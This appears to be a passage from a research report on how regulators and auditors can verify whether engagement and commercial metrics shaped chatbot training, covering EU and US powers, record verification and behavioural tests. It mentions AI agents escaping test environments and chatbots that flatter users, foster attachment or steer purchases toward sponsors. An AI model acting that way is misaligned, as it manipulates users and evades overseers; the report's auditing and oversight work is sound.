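Proposals that the company turned down are also worth requesting. A refusal to train on engagement predictions would support the company's denial better than the absence of any record would, but the reason matters. A team that refused because the scores were too easy to exploit, as Meta's did, might change its mind once it had better scores.

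A single record showing that commercial metrics shaped training can disprove a developer's denial, but records that show no such influence support the denial only if the set is complete and unedited, which has to be checked separately.

### What European law makes developers write down

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can serve many purposes, such as GPT and Claude) to keep a technical file that states, among other things, "what the model is designed to optimise for" (Annex XI). Developers only have to describe this objective, so one that trained a model on user retention and said so in the file would have complied with this requirement.

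How much the description reveals depends on how developers fill it in. Oliver and Bommasani provide a ready-made form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the transparency chapter of a voluntary code that companies can use to demonstrate compliance. The form recommends 400 words on the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and 200 on how and why the developer made its key design choices. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

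The form's sample answer describes a model that learned to predict the next word and then went through post-training "on a dataset of human preferences" to make it more useful and align it with human values. A developer whose labellers ranked answers by how engaging they were, as Meta's did, could copy that sentence without lying. The form also has a box for "user data", but ticking it doesn't show whether the data were conversations or votes. The field for a model's ancestors covers only models that the developer modified or fine-tuned and that were already on the market, so an unreleased model that only supplied training answers would not appear there. The question about reasons is more promising, because a company that adopted a signal for its link with retention would have to mention that link or leave out its actual reason.

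Few people are allowed to read the answers. The form marks the items on training objectives and design choices for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and for national authorities, which have to go through the AI Office. Businesses that build on the model don't receive them. The AI Office itself gets them only on request, and according to Oliver and Bommasani, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. Officials must keep the contents confidential. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information, so a developer can lawfully refuse a journalist who asks for its Annex XI description.

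Signatories must update the file when a model changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market. An official could therefore compare what a developer wrote about its objectives in 2026 with what it writes in 2030.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Companies that breach them risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

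The most useful power for this purpose is the request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the technical file and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The provider must answer and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, which makes the answer stronger evidence than a blog post.

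The Commission can ask for OpenAI's launch minutes only if it can connect them to an obligation. It could plausibly do this in two ways. If a developer's file describes a model as optimised for helpfulness, officials could ask for reward configurations and launch criteria to check that description. Developers of the most advanced models must also address certain large-scale risks. Help Net Security's list of these includes harmful manipulation, and a reward for keeping people talking could contribute to that risk. Both arguments are reasonable readings of the Act, but no court has ruled on either, and a company could contest them.

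If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, as described on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules. Access may extend to the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and may include every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

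That is more access than any outside researcher has. But access to a model doesn't include records of how the developer chose it, so officials would still rely mainly on requests for information to learn about the reward formula and the launch decision.

Amendments from the summer of 2026 extend the Commission's authority from models to products. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission now has sole authority over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The amendments also gave the Commission powers to inspect, which matter because A/B tests and usage dashboards belong to the product as much as to the model. The Commission published draft procedural rules for such cases on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt them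 by the end of the year.

The European Commission can ask a company about a product through a simple request or a formal decision. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company need not answer a simple request, but can be fined if it chooses to answer and misleads. Under a formal decision, it can also be fined for an incomplete answer. Readers who see a report that the Commission "has asked" about a chatbot should check which form it used.

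### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

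Borak quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the requests, to more than 30 companies, concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. Mondaq's fuller account makes it unlikely that the last topic included training objectives. It describes one set of questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. A second set, about copyright and the public summaries of training content, went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries. The second set concerns the material a model was trained on, so the answers would not show what training rewarded.

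The Commission's follow-up questions had even less to do with commercial matters. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that officials were still analysing the answers to the first round. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the new questions cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes in the companies' safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the publicly known questions concerns retention, time spent or advertising.

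This depends on priorities and staff as well as law. Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission has also called informal technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice", and the public sees little of those. In an open letter relayed by Uuk, several organisations and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, but their examples are computing power and evaluation results.

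An outsider can still try to get officials to look into the subject. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. A complaint would give officials a reason to use their powers if it cited a precise public denial, presented evidence against it, and identified the part of the technical file that would settle the matter. The person complaining is unlikely to see the documents, because under the 2026 regulation the Commission gives access to its file only to the company under investigation, and only after sending it preliminary findings.

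### American regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has come closer than any other authority to demanding the records in the table. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic. Its announcement listed "monetize user engagement" first among the practices the agency wanted to know about (FTC, 2025).

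The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is a useful model for a request. It covers the period from January 1, 2022, and requires a company official to swear to the answers. Companies must describe any link they have drawn between revenue and measurements of use, including their research on it. They must also describe plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, and any features or practices designed or likely to do so. Including practices that were likely to have this effect avoids a dispute about intention. The order also requires monthly figures for daily active users, monthly active users and minutes spent.

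A separate part of the order covers training. A company that developed its own model must explain how, and for which uses, it trained, fine-tuned and tested the model. For each version, it must give the main metrics and thresholds it used to judge whether the version met its deployment standards, and the job title of whoever approved it. Frank answers could connect an engagement plan to a training method and a launch decision. But the order doesn't explicitly require the company to disclose the reward signal, and the part on deployment is mostly about harm to users, so a company could describe its training in general terms and leave out the connection.

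The order mostly asks for "documents sufficient to show" a practice, which lets the company choose which documents are sufficient. A request for all documents on a launch decision would be more likely to turn up an awkward message from an engineer, but it would cost everyone much more. An outsider could request all documents for a few named launches and sufficient documents for the rest.

Companies had 45 days from service to respond, so the original deadline fell before OpenAI published its advertising principles in January 2026. The answers could therefore cover the HH release of April 2025, but probably not the models to which "We do not optimize for time spent" applies. The FTC also uses orders of this type for studies that, in its words, "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose". Any public report from the study would include confidential commercial information only in aggregate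 or without names, so it might show that several companies tie engagement to training without revealing which ones.

The FTC has since opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed it on September 30 without giving details, and that the agency has not said whether it has found any violations. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) cites CNBC as reporting that the agency was preparing to request documents and testimony from executives. The known background is AI systems that acted beyond their instructions, so the investigation may not cover commercial metrics.

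The FTC has a legal basis for asking about them because it enforces a law against deceptive business conduct. A company that falsely told customers it did not optimise for time spent would risk a charge of deception even if the model harmed no one. In a draft policy statement, the FTC (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The statement is a proposal and concerns ideology, but a hidden commercial aim can mislead customers in the same way, and the agency would have to explain why it treated the two differently.

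### State officials, legislatures and courts

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to AI companies asking them to separate revenue optimisation from decisions about safety. The letter has no legal force, and a company that kept its revenue team out of safety reviews could still use return rates to choose among models that had all passed them. The letter is most useful for prompting companies to answer publicly. If a company says it has made this separation, outsiders could check the claim against the attendance list and criteria of a launch review.

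California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that private bodies certify AI systems based on the harm the systems might do. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed a state register of who may carry out AI audits. Neither bill would give auditors access to a reward configuration unless the audit's terms included training objectives. Illinois SB 315 is likewise useful here only if its audits cover training objectives. An auditor who checks only that a company follows its safety plan could pass a model trained on retention, because the plan may never mention retention.

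A private person can compel a company to hand over records only through a lawsuit. In American federal courts, each side can use discovery to demand documents and question witnesses under oath about anything relevant to a claim or defence, provided the request is proportionate and the material is not legally privileged. Discovery can reach emails, drafts and dashboards that no regulator has asked for, but records of training objectives have to be relevant to the lawsuit. A copyright case is largely about which texts the company used, whereas a case about deceptive advertising, or about harm from a chatbot built to hold attention, gives the plaintiff a reason to ask for reward weights and the minutes of launch meetings.

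Discovery is slow and expensive, and it gives evidence to the parties in the lawsuit, not to the public. The judge can restrict sensitive documents to the lawyers and their experts. The public then learns only what appears in open filings or at trial, and the case may settle before either happens. In practice, a researcher or journalist can follow the court record and look for exhibits that match the documents listed in the table.

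### Terms for voluntary access

A developer can give outsiders access to its records even where no law requires it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company could see a reward configuration on the day an engineer changes it. But Amodei's concern was safety, and Keith reports that he argued the industry should slow down so that safety measures can catch up. Unless the evaluators' terms mention commercial metrics, they might have no right to see the records that would show whether those metrics shaped training.

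The scope of any such arrangement should therefore list the statements to be tested, the models and dates, and all six routes. "Review of training practices" is too vague, and "review of safety" would let the company reject a question about return rates as out of scope. The terms should also require the auditor to report every record the company refused to provide, since an unexplained gap in the launch minutes may matter more than anything in the minutes it provided.

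Documents are seldom clear on their own, so the auditor also needs to talk to the people who set the weights, wrote the labeller guidelines and attended the launch reviews. An engineer interviewed beside a manager or company lawyer has reason to be careful, and one who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement may need a written release before saying anything. The auditor, rather than the company, should choose whom to interview.

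A fair compromise on publication would give the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct errors and mark trade secrets, but no power to change or block the conclusion. Without such a clause, the public would see only the audits that went well. If ten developers each commissioned an audit and the four that failed kept their reports private, readers would find six clean reports and no failures.

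Payment is the hardest term to settle. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the company that pays, even if nobody asks for a favour. A fund paid for by several developers, with someone else choosing the auditor, would weaken that incentive. If the company has to pay directly, it can at least fix the fee in advance and pay it whatever the audit finds.

Outsiders can use the Commission's 2026 regulation as a standard for judging an evaluator's independence. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with the developer, and any contracts between them during at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but an embedded evaluator on the developer's payroll would find it hard to show independence. The developer may object to an expert and give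 reasons, but only the Commission can end the appointment. This gives the expert much more freedom than a voluntary arrangement that the company can cancel at a week's notice.

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Developers have an interest in keeping some of these records private. A reward configuration may take months of experiments to develop, and a competitor could save a lot of money by copying it. This is a good argument against publishing the file, but a weak one against letting a few people read it under strict conditions.

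The Commission's regulation describes such conditions for its own case files, which may contain other companies' secrets. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the documents without redactions, in some cases only at the Commission's premises. They may use what they learn only for the case and may not share it, even with the company that hired them. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with that company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation's end. In exceptional cases, the Commission can still withhold a document altogether. The arrangement exists to protect a company's right to defend itself, but a developer and an auditor could write the same terms into a contract.

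The auditor can then publish much less than they have read. A finding that no component of the reward used session length, or a prediction of it, would be of almost no use to a competitor. If the company offers to black out every component it considers non-commercial before the auditor sees the file, the auditor should refuse. A component called "quality" could be a model that predicts whether the user will come back, and the auditor could learn this only from its definition and training labels.

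Reward configurations, launch criteria, bonus rules and drafts of a specification contain no user conversations, so requesting them raises few privacy concerns. Usage data can also be requested without exposing anyone's chats. The FTC's order, for example, requires medians and high percentiles of minutes per session, by month and age group. Preference data is harder to examine privately, because an auditor may need to read actual conversations to see what users were voting on. The auditor can do this on the company's own systems, with names removed, and take away only counts. Even then, the sample should be small and the readers few, because a person who mentioned their job, town and illness could still be identified.

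## Checking that the records are complete and genuine

A company under audit supplies most of the evidence about itself. It could leave out or edit an awkward file, or describe a training run that never took place. Even an honest company can lose files. An auditor therefore has to test the records before relying on them, and the natural starting point is the model that the public uses.

### Tracing a model back to its origins

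The auditor first has to establish that the model in the records is the one users interact with. The company can compute a hash of the weights file on its live servers while the auditor watches, then compare it with the hash of the archived file. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. If the live servers run a compressed copy of the weights, the hashes will differ, so the auditor also needs the compression script and has to rerun it on the archived file.

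From there the auditor works backwards. The archive should show which run produced the released checkpoint, which checkpoint that run started from, and which code, configuration and data files it used. The auditor then looks for the same records for the starting checkpoint, and repeats this back to the model trained on raw text. The history often branches, because developers sometimes average the weights of several checkpoints, and because earlier models may have written some of the training answers (route 6).

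Suppose the configuration for a released model's reinforcement learning run lists three reward models. Paid raters supplied the labels for two of them. The labels for the third, called "satisfaction", came from a database query that combines thumbs-up votes with a table of users who returned within seven days. An outsider would have to read that query to learn that retention was part of the reward.

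If run 212 started from weights that match no declared run, some training is missing from the records. The auditor should report this gap in the tree even if the company can't explain it.

### Why the auditor must read every reward configuration

A developer may have hundreds of configuration files, and an auditor who is short of time will be tempted to read a sample. Suppose there are 400 files and the auditor reads 60 at random, leaving 340 unread. If 20 of the 400 contain a retention term, the chance that all 20 are among the unread files is

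(340/400) × (339/399) × … × (321/381) ≈ 0.04.

A 4% risk may be acceptable, but the risk is higher if fewer files contain the term. The auditor has a 44% chance of missing it if five files contain it, and an 85% chance if only one does. To have a 95% chance of finding the term when only one file contains it, the auditor would have to read 380 of the 400. Since a single file could refute the developer's claim, the auditor has to read all 400.

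Checking every configuration is less work than it sounds, because successive ones usually differ by a few lines and a simple program can list every reward component that appears in any of them. The auditor can then focus on what each component measures. Sampling is better suited to questions where a few exceptions would not matter, such as whether labellers generally followed their guidelines. Even then, the auditor should draw the sample only after the company hands over a complete list of the files.

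### Matching declared runs to computing time

Reading every file in the archive does not help if the company left a run out of it. But training occupies chips, and the use of chips leaves traces in systems that the training team may not control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a cloud provider could calculate a customer's use from its allocation logs and billing records:

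operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips.

A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations if it runs at 40% of that speed for ten days. The auditor adds up the operations in the declared runs and compares the total with the logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this kind of accounting to support claims that something did not happen, because verified work that fills a data centre's whole capacity leaves no room for an undeclared run.

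The total a company declares rarely matches the computation its chips performed exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

That margin is much too wide for this purpose, because reward models take little compute to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, trained on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each, would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 290 hours on one of the chips above. If an auditor could account for a million chip-hours to within 5%, the unexplained 50,000 chip-hours would still be enough to train that reward model about 170 times. *Verifying International Agreements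 on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to computing that uses thousands of chips over several months.

The list of jobs is more useful than the totals, because the software that assigns chips to jobs normally records each job's name, owner and start time. The auditor can then ask which declared run each job belonged to. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider also has billing records that the developer cannot edit.

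### Sealing records when they are made

A hash protects much better against later editing if the company computes it on the day it creates the file and deposits the hash with someone outside. Years later, the auditor can hash the file again and compare the two. The deposit won't reveal the contents if the company adds a long random string to the file before hashing it. Without that string, an outsider could guess the contents of a short configuration file, hash each guess and look for a match. If each new entry also includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can remove a record from the middle of the series without detection.

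Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) apply these techniques to every step of a training run in *ReplayAudit*, and they warn that sealing a record does not make it truthful. Sealing also cannot reveal earlier edits. A hash computed today would not show whether somebody edited OpenAI's April 2025 launch review last year. For older files, the auditor has to look for copies outside the team's control, such as backups, email attachments and the company's version control history.

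Sealing would be especially useful for release decisions (route 3). A company that sealed its launch criteria before the A/B test results came in could not rewrite them afterwards to suit the winning version. *SciCheck* (2026) includes a similar precaution for training, in which the developer posts the dataset, settings and procedure before the run begins.

### Repeating parts of the training

Even sealed records may misdescribe the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced proof-of-training-data, a procedure for convincing a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. The developer gives the verifier the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier chooses a segment of the training, loads the checkpoint from its start, trains on the data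 listed for that segment, and compares the result with the checkpoint from its end. The verifier repeats the training without changes; removing a component to measure its effect is a different experiment.

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier reruns only a segment. Because tiny hardware differences prevent an exact match, the verifier measures the gap between the original and repeated results as a fraction of how far the weights moved during that segment, and accepts a small gap.

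Choi and colleagues also devised tests that require less computation and can cover every segment. A model briefly does unusually well on the text it has just learned from, so the verifier can check whether this improvement appears at the right checkpoint. The developer must also derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, which stops it from searching for a start or order that would make a false dataset appear to lead to the real model. With 1% of the data sampled, these tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

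The experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and published checkpoints of the Pythia models, with up to 1 billion. The tests exposed faked histories that joined two separate runs or filled a gap with invented checkpoints. They would miss a modest amount of secret data in a few segments. The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model writes its answers during training and nobody can specify the data in advance. This is a serious gap, since a retention score in the reward (route 1) would usually influence the model at that stage.

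In the ReplayAudit experiments, Xia and colleagues have since reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power and trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. For an exact replay, each checkpoint must include the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place reached in the data.

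The developer seals all of this before a random draw decides which steps the auditor will repeat. As with configuration files, checking 10 steps out of 200 catches a single false step 5% of the time and ten false steps 41% of the time. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by focusing on steps with unusual statistics. That group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the provider had skipped the update. *OVIG* (2026) likewise replays the training between two committed checkpoints on a device belonging to a committee of verifiers.

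In principle, a developer could make reinforcement learning checkable too by logging every answer the model wrote and every score it received. An auditor could then rescore a sample of the answers with the declared reward model. The developer would have to store far more data and seal the log as training went on.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

An auditor who repeats training has to see the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets a company prove mathematically that it carried out a stated calculation, without revealing the private inputs. But these proofs take a long time to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters.

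Newer proof systems can handle larger models. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one LoRA step on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 200 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 23 days, while the training itself would take little more than half an hour.

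Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by leaving training out of the proof. The developer seals a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts them. The researchers estimate that a proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operations their prototype covers. An auditor could use this method to check a property of a secret model, but would learn nothing about how the developer had trained it.

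A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program out of its operator's reach and can sign a statement of what it ran. Using one is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof, but Xia and colleagues note in their review of proof overhead that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. Baker and colleagues add that chip-based verification still has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

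Even a perfect proof would show only which data and code produced the weights, not why the company chose that data and code. If the auditor can see what each component measures, the proof can expose a retention score in the reward (route 1) or user votes among the preference data (route 2). It can easily miss routes 3 to 5. A company could train ten candidates, each with a flawless proof, and release the one that brought the most users back. The proof might also omit the company's instructions to labellers and its reasons for adding a clause to the model specification.

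### Testing whether particular data was used

An auditor may suspect that the company trained on data it did not declare, such as a collection of conversations that users had marked with a heart. A membership test looks for traces of that data in the model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses the fact that models tend to predict text they were trained on better than similar text they have not seen. The auditor needs the probability the model assigns to each token, some documents already known to be in or out of the training data, and, for fine-tuning, access to the model as it was before fine-tuning. Ordinary chatbot users seldom have all this, but a cooperating company could provide it.

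When Niu and colleagues allowed the test to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, it found about 16% of the scientific papers used in the original training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, 15% of the synthetic texts used to fine-tune a smaller one, and 53% of the medical records used to fine-tune another. At the 15% rate, an accusation about a single document would be risky. Suppose a company trained on 100 of 1,000 suspect conversations. The test would correctly flag 15 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong.

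Testing a whole collection works much better. When half the documents in a collection of 30 to 100 came from the training data, the test detected a difference from unused documents in roughly 75% to 100% of the collections of papers and in at least 96% of the collections from the two fine-tuning sets. But the unused documents must closely resemble the suspect ones, or the test may detect a difference in topic or length instead.

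Reinforcement learning leaves a different kind of trace, because the model has no fixed answer to memorise. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with their checkpoints from before this training. For each prompt, its test measured how much more often the model succeeded after training and how far its answers had shifted. On maths problems, the test ranked a prompt used in training above an unused one 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It found 7% to 15% of the used prompts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It did little better than guessing on problems the model could already solve.

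Liu and colleagues caution that their method needs tasks with checkable answers and does not directly extend to training on subjective preferences, such as users' votes. A positive result on any membership test also cannot show why a company trained on a conversation. The company might have chosen the conversation because the user came back the next day, or because it was about tax law.

### Asking the people who were there

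Some of the most important facts may never have been written down. A remark about return rates might have decided the outcome of a launch meeting without appearing in the minutes. In the GPT-4o case, outsiders learned from employees, not documents, that the test results had included return rates.

An auditor can interview several people separately and ask each for details that others can confirm. "Which numbers were on the screen when you chose this version?" is better than "Did you optimise for engagement?" because the answer doesn't depend on how people define engagement. The auditor should include people who were overruled and, where possible, people who have left the company. If two accounts differ, the auditor can check the records for the date in question.

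Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and well tried in other fields, but are unsure how well they would work. Interviews fail if people can lie without being caught, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Their report is about states that break international agreements, whereas a developer's employees who used retention data may see nothing wrong with it. That would give them less reason to lie, but also less reason to come forward.

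A lack of reports from insiders is only weak evidence that commercial metrics did not shape training. If 20 people knew that the training reward included user retention, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be 36% (0.95²⁰). Colleagues influence one another, so the actual chance could be higher.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is uneven. The EU's AI Act extends the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true, but those who go to the press are protected only under narrower conditions, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. Training a model on user retention is not in itself a breach, so an employee would have a stronger claim to protection if they reported that the company's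 technical file misstates what the model was designed to optimise for.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, protects employees who tell a government agency about conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal. A false public denial that commercial metrics shaped training might qualify as deceptive business conduct. SB 53, the state's newer law on advanced AI, also has whistleblower rules, but they mainly cover catastrophic risks. Neither law necessarily protects an employee who copies confidential files, so a potential whistleblower should see a lawyer first. A whistleblower can also help without handing over a document, by giving an auditor its name and date so that the auditor can ask the company for it.

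## Testing the model's behaviour without inside access

An outsider with no records or informant can still question the chatbot. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. It can give direct evidence on claims about how the model behaves, such as OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It gives only indirect evidence on claims about how the model was trained, such as whether session length was part of the reward, because several kinds of training can produce the same behaviour.

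The tester works in a fixed order, first writing down what behaviour each route would produce, then writing the prompts, choosing the conditions to compare, and finding a model that ought to fail the test. Next, the tester asks each question repeatedly, scores the answers without knowing where they came from, and publishes everything.

### Predictions that can fail

A tester who reads the model's answers before making predictions can almost always find something in them that looks commercial. Testers therefore need to show that they made their predictions first, which they can do by filing them in a public registry that records the date.

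| Route | Behaviour to expect | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal | More of whatever raises the metric, even where it does nothing for the user: needless closing questions for session length, reasons to come back tomorrow for return rates | A system prompt that asks for the same habits |
| 2. User votes | Agreement, praise and warmth, because people vote on the answer in front of them | Paid labellers with the same tastes |
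| 3. Release choice | A sudden change between two versions, in any habit that users happened to respond to | Any other difference between the versions |
| 4. Prompts, rubrics and instructions | An effect confined to the conversations the team selected, such as first messages or shopping questions | Uneven coverage of topics in the web text |
| 5. Model specification | The same habit across many topics, in line with a clause of the document | Sample answers whose writers had that habit |
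| 6. Earlier models | Old mannerisms that persist after the developer has changed the reward | Web text that other chatbots wrote |

These predictions overlap too much for a test to identify one route, but a test can still show that they are wrong. If someone suspects that training rewarded a high return rate, but the chatbot invites nobody back in 1,000 goodbyes, the suspicion becomes much less plausible.

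The tester should also name one main measure in advance. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5% threshold for each, a model with no commercial bias would fail at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### Testing for attempts to hold attention

Four habits are worth separate tests, because a developer could train one of them away and leave the others.

To test for flattery, the tester can submit the same mediocre business plan twice, once as their own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks. The difference is a better measure of flattery than the praise itself, since some models praise everyone. To test for emotional attachment, the tester can play a lonely user and count replies in which the chatbot claims feelings or presents itself as a substitute for friends. To test for closing hooks, the tester can ask a question with a short and complete answer, such as the boiling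 point of ethanol, and count answers that end with a teaser or an offer. To test for resistance to goodbyes, the tester can write that they are going to bed and count replies that open a new topic or express disappointment.

Each set also needs cases where the behaviour being tested is innocent. For example, a closing question is useful when someone asks for a laptop recommendation but forgets to mention a budget. A scorer who counts every question mark will count polite, useful questions along with manipulative ones.

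Attachment builds up over many messages, so single questions are a poor test of it. An automated auditing agent could play the user in hundreds of long conversations, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people in general.

Outsiders can use DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests chatbots for "dark patterns", the designers' term for interface features that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, reports that 48% of the responses from 14 models to DarkBench's 660 prompts contained at least one dark pattern. That figure combines behaviours with different causes, including flattery and bias towards brands, and it describes models from early 2025 or before. A tester would do better to rerun the prompts than to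 quote the figure. However, the prompts are public, so a developer may have trained on them.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed set of scenarios. It sorts manipulative chatbot behaviour into five categories and eleven subcategories. One category is output that steers users towards prolonged or repeated use. For each subcategory, the researchers wrote a manipulative answer and a neutral one, then showed both to 34 participants. Participants readily noticed commercial agendas and intrusions on privacy, but they often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour. A lack of complaints from users is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot does not flatter them. The researchers also count a behaviour as a dark pattern whether or not anyone intended it, so finding one with these scenarios does not show what the developer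 intended.

### Testing for steered purchases

Purchases are easier to test, because the tester can build a choice in which one option is clearly better for the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues did this with flights in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). The system prompt for a booking site's chatbot encouraged it to favour certain airlines but did not order it to. Each trial offered a flight from a sponsor and one from a non-sponsor at little more than half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for every trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results.

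Eighteen of 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time when the user's message hinted at a well-paid job and 48.6% when it hinted at a poorly paid one.

The gap between rich and poor users is hard to interpret, because a model might suggest a more expensive flight to a wealthy traveller even without a sponsor. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, varied both the site's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by 78 to 80 points. Anyone who uses this design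 should therefore also run trials without the sponsorship instruction and count only the difference between the two sets of trials.

Both experiments put the commercial pressure in the system prompt. They show that many models will favour a sponsor when the operator hints that they should, which is a good reason to ask to see the system prompt. But they give no evidence about whether any developer trained its model to favour sponsors.

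The pressure can also come from a web page. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that shop on a user's behalf, using a simulated shop that could show sponsored products near the top of the search results. When it did, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 63.3% of the time, down from 100%. When the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot, purchases of it rose from 0 in 60 to 48 in 60. A tester who saw only the purchases might accuse the developer of favouring sponsors, even though the shop had arranged the page.

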